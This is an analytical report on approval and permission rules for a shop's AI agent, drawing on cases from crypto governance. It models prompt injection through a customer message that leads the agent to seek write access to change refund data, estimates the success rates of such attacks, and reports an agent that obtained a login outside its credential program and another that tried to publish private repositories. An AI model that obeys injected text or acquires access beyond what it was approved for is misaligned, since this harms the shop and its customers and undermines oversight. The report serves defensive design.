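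**Changes to the approval rules.** These changes get the strictest treatment because whoever controls the approving body controls every later grant. The theft at Drift is the main evidence for this. If an attacker again has a 10% chance of getting each person's approval, the chance of getting the required four out of five is 0.05%. If each person is unreachable 10% of the time, the group can't act 8% of the time, which matters little for changes that can wait. The five-day delay is a judgement. Recon warns that someone who steals the power to cancel proposals can block new ones, so the rules don't let the holders of that power veto their own removal.

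Approval software may itself need an urgent repair. In May 2026, for example, the Arbitrum Foundation reported a flaw in its timelock involving a function that could give up the right to propose changes. The shop can switch its agent off during such a repair, which is easier than stopping a protocol that holds people's deposits.

### Testing the rules

**A deceived approver.** An attacker hides an instruction in a customer's message, and the agent asks for write access to the orders table "to correct delivery errors". The table also holds refund instructions, which the attacker wants to change. Suppose each manager refuses 76% of bad requests, the rate for the best screen in the four-screen approval experiment, and the managers err independently. Two or more of the three then approve a bad request 15% of the time. The database administrator fails to notice a bad request within eight working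 hours 14% of the time, so the attack succeeds about 2% of the time.

The result is much worse if the managers are as inattentive as the testers in the Claude Code experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The managers then approve 95% of bad requests, and the attack succeeds 13% of the time. If half of all bad requests also look harmless to the administrator, however long the delay, the success rate rises to 54%. An AI reviewer that independently caught 89% of bad requests would lower that to about 6%, but the message that misled the agent might also mislead the reviewer.

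The rules therefore fail against a request that looks right to everyone. They do prevent one trick the thieves used at Drift, collecting signatures and using them later. The shop's software ties each manager's approval to the exact request and discards the approval after a day if the second manager hasn't agreed.

**An urgent repair at night.** At 2 a.m. a faulty update marks 600 paid orders as cancelled. The night engineer stops the update immediately. Correcting the orders by hand would take until noon, but the warehouse starts packing at six. Two of the four senior staff use the emergency route, which lets the agent change only order statuses, at up to 200 an hour. The agent finishes in three hours.

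If each senior person is unreachable 30% of the time at night, this route is unavailable on about 8% of nights, and the engineer has to work by hand. Requiring fewer approvals would make that rarer. Balancer's *Emergency subDAO* records that the exchange cut its emergency threshold from 4-of-7 to 3-of-7 to respond faster, with signers spread across time zones. If each signer were unreachable 30% of the time, this would cut the chance of a blocked response from 13% to 3%. But if an attacker had a 10% chance of controlling each signer, it would raise the chance of the attacker controlling enough signers to approve an action from 0.3% to 2.6%.

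Azure SRE Agent can similarly use a person's permission temporarily when it lacks its own, but Microsoft lets only an administrator authorise this. The shop requires two people to authorise its emergency grant because an attacker could cause a fault to obtain it. Even so, the emergency group is easier to capture than the shop's three managers (5.2% against 2.8%), and nobody reads a queue before the grant takes effect. A captured group could change up to 800 order statuses in four hours. Renewing the grant requires ordinary approval, which limits the damage but could leave a longer repair unfinished.

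Small grants can add up. If the agent receives five a day, each for 20 corrections, it can make up to 9,000 changes in 90 days without a manager approving any of them. That is half as many as it would have made with full write access. The shop therefore needs another limit, such as 300 changes under small grants in any 30 days, which allows at most 900 in 90 days. Raising that limit counts as a change to the approval rules.

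Permissions can also combine after one of them has ended. Suppose an agent gets eight hours' access to customer records on Monday and asks to email a supplier on Tuesday. It may still have the records in its memory. Parkinson and colleagues propose software that tracks the kinds of data an agent has had access to until somebody clears its memory. In their simulated attack, an agent gained read access to eight private code repositories and tried to publish the contents. The software blocked this both during the access and after it had ended. It also grouped the agent's further requests, so the owner saw a single request for 22 repositories. The simulation illustrates the design but doesn't show how well it would work in a real company.

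Under the same rule, the shop's software would refuse Tuesday's request. The rule fails if the agent passes the records to another owner's agent, or if someone has wrongly labelled a tool as unable to send data outside the company. It also blocks some legitimate work, such as emailing customers about their own orders, unless a person approves an exception.

An agent can also gain power without sending a request through the approval software. Microsoft's agent did this when it obtained a login from a researcher instead of from the program that was supposed to issue its credentials. Microsoft also found that an outside tool could expand what it offered without notice after a company had approved it, and that the standard for connecting such tools to agents had no way to detect this. The shop could compute a hash of each tool's description and treat any change in the hash as a new request. But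 Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's computer can change its behaviour at any time, and the description may stay the same. The shop therefore has to limit the data these tools can receive.
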